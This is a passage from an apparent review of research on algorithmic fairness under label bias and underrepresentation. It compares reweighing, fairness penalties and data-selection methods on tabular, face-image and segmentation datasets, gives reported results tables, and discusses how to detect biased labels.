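There are at least two likely reasons. The groups have different base rates, so the theorem doesn't apply. And many of the 100 settings involve bias too mild for a constraint to help, including ten in which positives and negatives go missing at the same rate.

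Reweighing can be stable without being right. It gives women and men the same weighted share of high earners, which in the Adult data is 24.9% if nobody is missing and 22.3% if nine in ten high-earning women are missing. The planted bias hardly changes the weighted data, which explains the stability, but both shares are about twice the 11.4% of women who are high earners in the original data.

Sharma and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the stability of reweighing. They divide people into four kinds by group and label, and let $\alpha$ be the size of the smallest kind divided by that of the largest. With enough data, they prove, the error of the reweighted classifier is at most

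$$\frac{16}{\alpha^3}\times \text{the error of the best classifier}$$

plus a small amount. Since $\alpha$ is at most 1, this guarantees nothing unless the best classifier's error rate is below about 6%. In Adult, $\alpha$ is roughly 0.08, so the multiplier is about 34,000. The theorem shows that the loss stays bounded however many records are missing, but it can't account for the good results in the experiments.

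### Missing people and wrong labels

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, published in July 2025, compares the damage from two deliberately introduced biases. It covers seven datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, and uses Adult twice, with people grouped once by sex and once by marital status. In each setting, the researchers trained ordinary classifiers ten times, without letting them use the group label directly.

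The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups on untouched data, in percentage points.

| Dataset and grouping | Original data | 80% of group B missing | All of group B missing | 20% of group B's positives mislabelled | 80% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 52 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 62 |
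| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Violent crime by community, race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 62 |
| Employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 21 |

In the Adult data, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data. Removing 80% of a group had almost no effect in most datasets.

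The researchers conclude that the fairness literature overemphasises under-representation. But they removed people at random, whatever their label. This distorts group proportions, which is a milder problem than selectively losing positives, so the results don't show that missing positives are harmless. Their model of label bias, however, is exactly the same as Blum and Stangl's.

The evidence is weaker for the paper's most striking claim, that under weak label bias it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. With 20% of positives mislabelled, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation across the ten runs. The exception was the Adult dataset grouped by marital status, where the gap narrowed by 13 points with a standard deviation of 6.

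Wrong labels widened the gap by an amount that depended on proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group. The researchers trained a second model to guess the group and measured how often it ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.998 for sex on the chest X-rays but only 0.68 for race on the employment data.

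When the data contain strong proxies for group membership, a classifier can learn a separate, biased rule for group B without affecting its predictions for group A. When the proxies are weak, the wrong labels affect predictions for both groups. In the employment data, the gap in true positive rates stayed small because the advantaged group's rate fell too, so the small gap doesn't mean that the wrong labels did little harm.

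Removing the feature most closely tied to marital status greatly reduced unfairness in Adult but did almost nothing on the employment data. This remedy conflicts with Blum and Stangl's approach, which relies on applying different rules to the two groups. The paper doesn't test any fairness constraint, so it shows the damage that equal opportunity is supposed to repair, but not whether equal opportunity repairs it. The chest X-rays would be a natural place to test such a constraint. About 41% of the men and 40% of the women have a recorded condition, so at least the base rates are nearly equal.

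### Photographs of faces

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, compared fair methods with ordinary training on data with deliberately added label bias. The classifiers predicted a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers grouped people by race in two datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, and by whether they wore heavy makeup in the third, LFW-A.

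FairBatch adjusts the selection of examples during training to meet a fairness measure. FERM adds a fairness penalty to the training objective. The new method, Fair-BADS, learns a weight for each training example, using a small extra set of examples with fair labels, and pulls the models for different groups towards a common centre. The table gives accuracy at the higher of two levels of bias (0.4), with the equal opportunity gap in percentage points in brackets.

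| | UTKFace | LFW-A | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.0% (29) | 82.1% (19) | 65.6% (40) |
| FairBatch | 72.1% (29) | 78.0% (18) | 62.9% (36) |
| FERM | 78.0% (30) | 82.9% (13) | 62.8% (42) |
| Fair-BADS, Wasserstein version | 78.7% (31) | 85.9% (5) | 66.2% (35) |

FairBatch was less accurate than ordinary training on all three datasets, and on UTKFace it lost nearly five points without narrowing the gap. FERM had mixed results. If the test labels are clean, fair training on biased labels clearly failed to improve accuracy in these cases.

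But the paper doesn't report whether the planted bias also affected the test labels. If it did, a method that undid the bias would lose measured accuracy for doing so. For example, if half of a group are positives and the test data list 40% of those positives as negatives, a perfect classifier would score only 80% in that group. Until somebody settles this, the figures aren't strong evidence against constraints.

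The theorem's conditions are also doubtful here. Zhang and colleagues chose makeup because it is closely related to gender, so the groups in LFW-A have very different base rates. The results favour Fair-BADS, which gained almost four points over ordinary training on LFW-A, but it had extra information about which labels to trust. When they replaced the fair examples with guesses from an image model trained on other data, accuracy on LFW-A fell from 85.9% to 84.7%. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

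### Outlines drawn by biased annotators

In image segmentation, a model outlines an object by deciding whether each pixel belongs to it. The model learns from outlines drawn by human annotators, who may draw them too tightly or too loosely for some groups of people. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tested fairness penalties on this kind of error.

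Researchers used 30,000 photographs of faces, left the men's outlines unchanged, and shrank a chosen share of the women's. They also used microscope images of cells that had both a tight and a loose outline. They tinted some of these images, treated them as the disadvantaged group, and gave each tinted image its loose outline. They also had the correct outlines, so they could score models against those.

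The score is the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the total area that either covers. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the gap between the groups in percentage points.

| Training method | Faces, half of the women's outlines shrunk | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1% (5.5) | 91.2% (4.4) |
| Equalised odds penalty | 93.0% (5.7) | 91.9% (3.6) |
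| Demographic parity penalty | 93.0% (5.6) | 92.0% (3.4) |
| Training with a reference group | 96.8% (0.5) | 91.8% (3.6) |

The penalties did not help on the face dataset and helped slightly on the cell dataset. On a third dataset of skin lesions, the equalised odds penalty narrowed the gap from 19.6 to 13.9 points but lowered the average score from 81.7% to 79.8%. However, those lesions have no single correct outline, only outlines from several annotators who disagreed.

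A small example suggests why the penalties failed on the faces. Suppose a woman's face covers 1,000 pixels and the shrunken outline covers 800. A model that copies the shrunken outline finds all 800 recorded face pixels, so its measured true positive rate is 100%, although the real one is 80%. A model that draws the correct outline also scores 100%, but it appears to have 200 false positives. The equal opportunity penalty is therefore the same for both models, and the equalised odds penalty is higher for the correct one.

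The errors go in one direction, as in Blum and Stangl's labelling bias, but they aren't random. They all lie at the edge of the face, where a model can learn them. Planted errors in tables of loan applicants or defendants usually satisfy this condition automatically.

The method in the last row of the table uses the sound group differently. During training, it learns the shared features of faces and a separate drawing style for each group. To make predictions, it draws everybody in the style of the reference group, here the men. It also did better than ordinary training when all the women's outlines were shrunk, narrowing the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points.

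Like Blum and Stangl's constraint, this method relies on good data from one group to correct the treatment of the other, but it does not require equal rates. Someone has to know which group has the better outlines. Parikh and colleagues also tried choosing that group automatically, based on which was easier for the model to learn. On the faces with half of the women's outlines shrunk, this left a gap of 4.2 points instead of 0.5.

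The experiment also shows that a fairness audit on biased labels can show an improvement when the real gap has grown. When the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the given outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, but the gap measured against the correct outlines rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

### Looking for bias without true labels

Parikh and colleagues suggest looking for places where a model's confident predictions differ from the training labels. Each model checks only images it was not trained on, so it cannot simply repeat memorised labels. On the faces, this method flagged about 3% of the labelled area for both men and women before any corruption. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, it flagged 15% for women and still about 3% for men. When all of the women's outlines were shrunk, the signal weakened because the models had learned to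 make the same error.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes a different warning sign, based on how much better a classifier separates positives from negatives in one group than in the other. As the researchers added label bias, this measure rose on nearly all the datasets, though barely on COMPAS. They concede that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from sound data about groups that really differ.

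Favier and colleagues work out when recorded labels can show whether two groups' true base rates are equal. In a made-up dataset, a classifier predicts success from a person's degree. All the men with a bachelor's degree have a negative label and all the men with a doctorate have a positive one. If labelling errors occur at random within each group and label, no man's label can be wrong, since errors would have left a mixture of labels at both degree levels. The men's true base rate is therefore 5/7, or 71%, as recorded. The women's labels are more mixed, and a similar argument puts their true base rate between 27% and 41%. The men's rate is outside that range, so the two groups' true base rates can't be equal if the errors are random in this way.

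The same records do fit another explanation. At every level of education, women's recorded success rate is two thirds of men's. This would happen if men and women with the same degree were equally successful, but a third of successful women were wrongly labelled unsuccessful. Under this explanation, the groups' base rates differ because their levels of education differ.

In a second made-up dataset, the labels are mixed at every level for both sexes. The sexes could then have equal base rates, but the common rate could be anything from one third to two thirds, so the records don't determine the correction. The calculations also require the exact recorded success rate for each kind of person, which a small sample can't provide.

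No such check exists for missing records. Favier and colleagues prove that, however large the recorded difference between the groups, some pattern of missing positives and negatives could have produced it even if the groups' base rates were equal.
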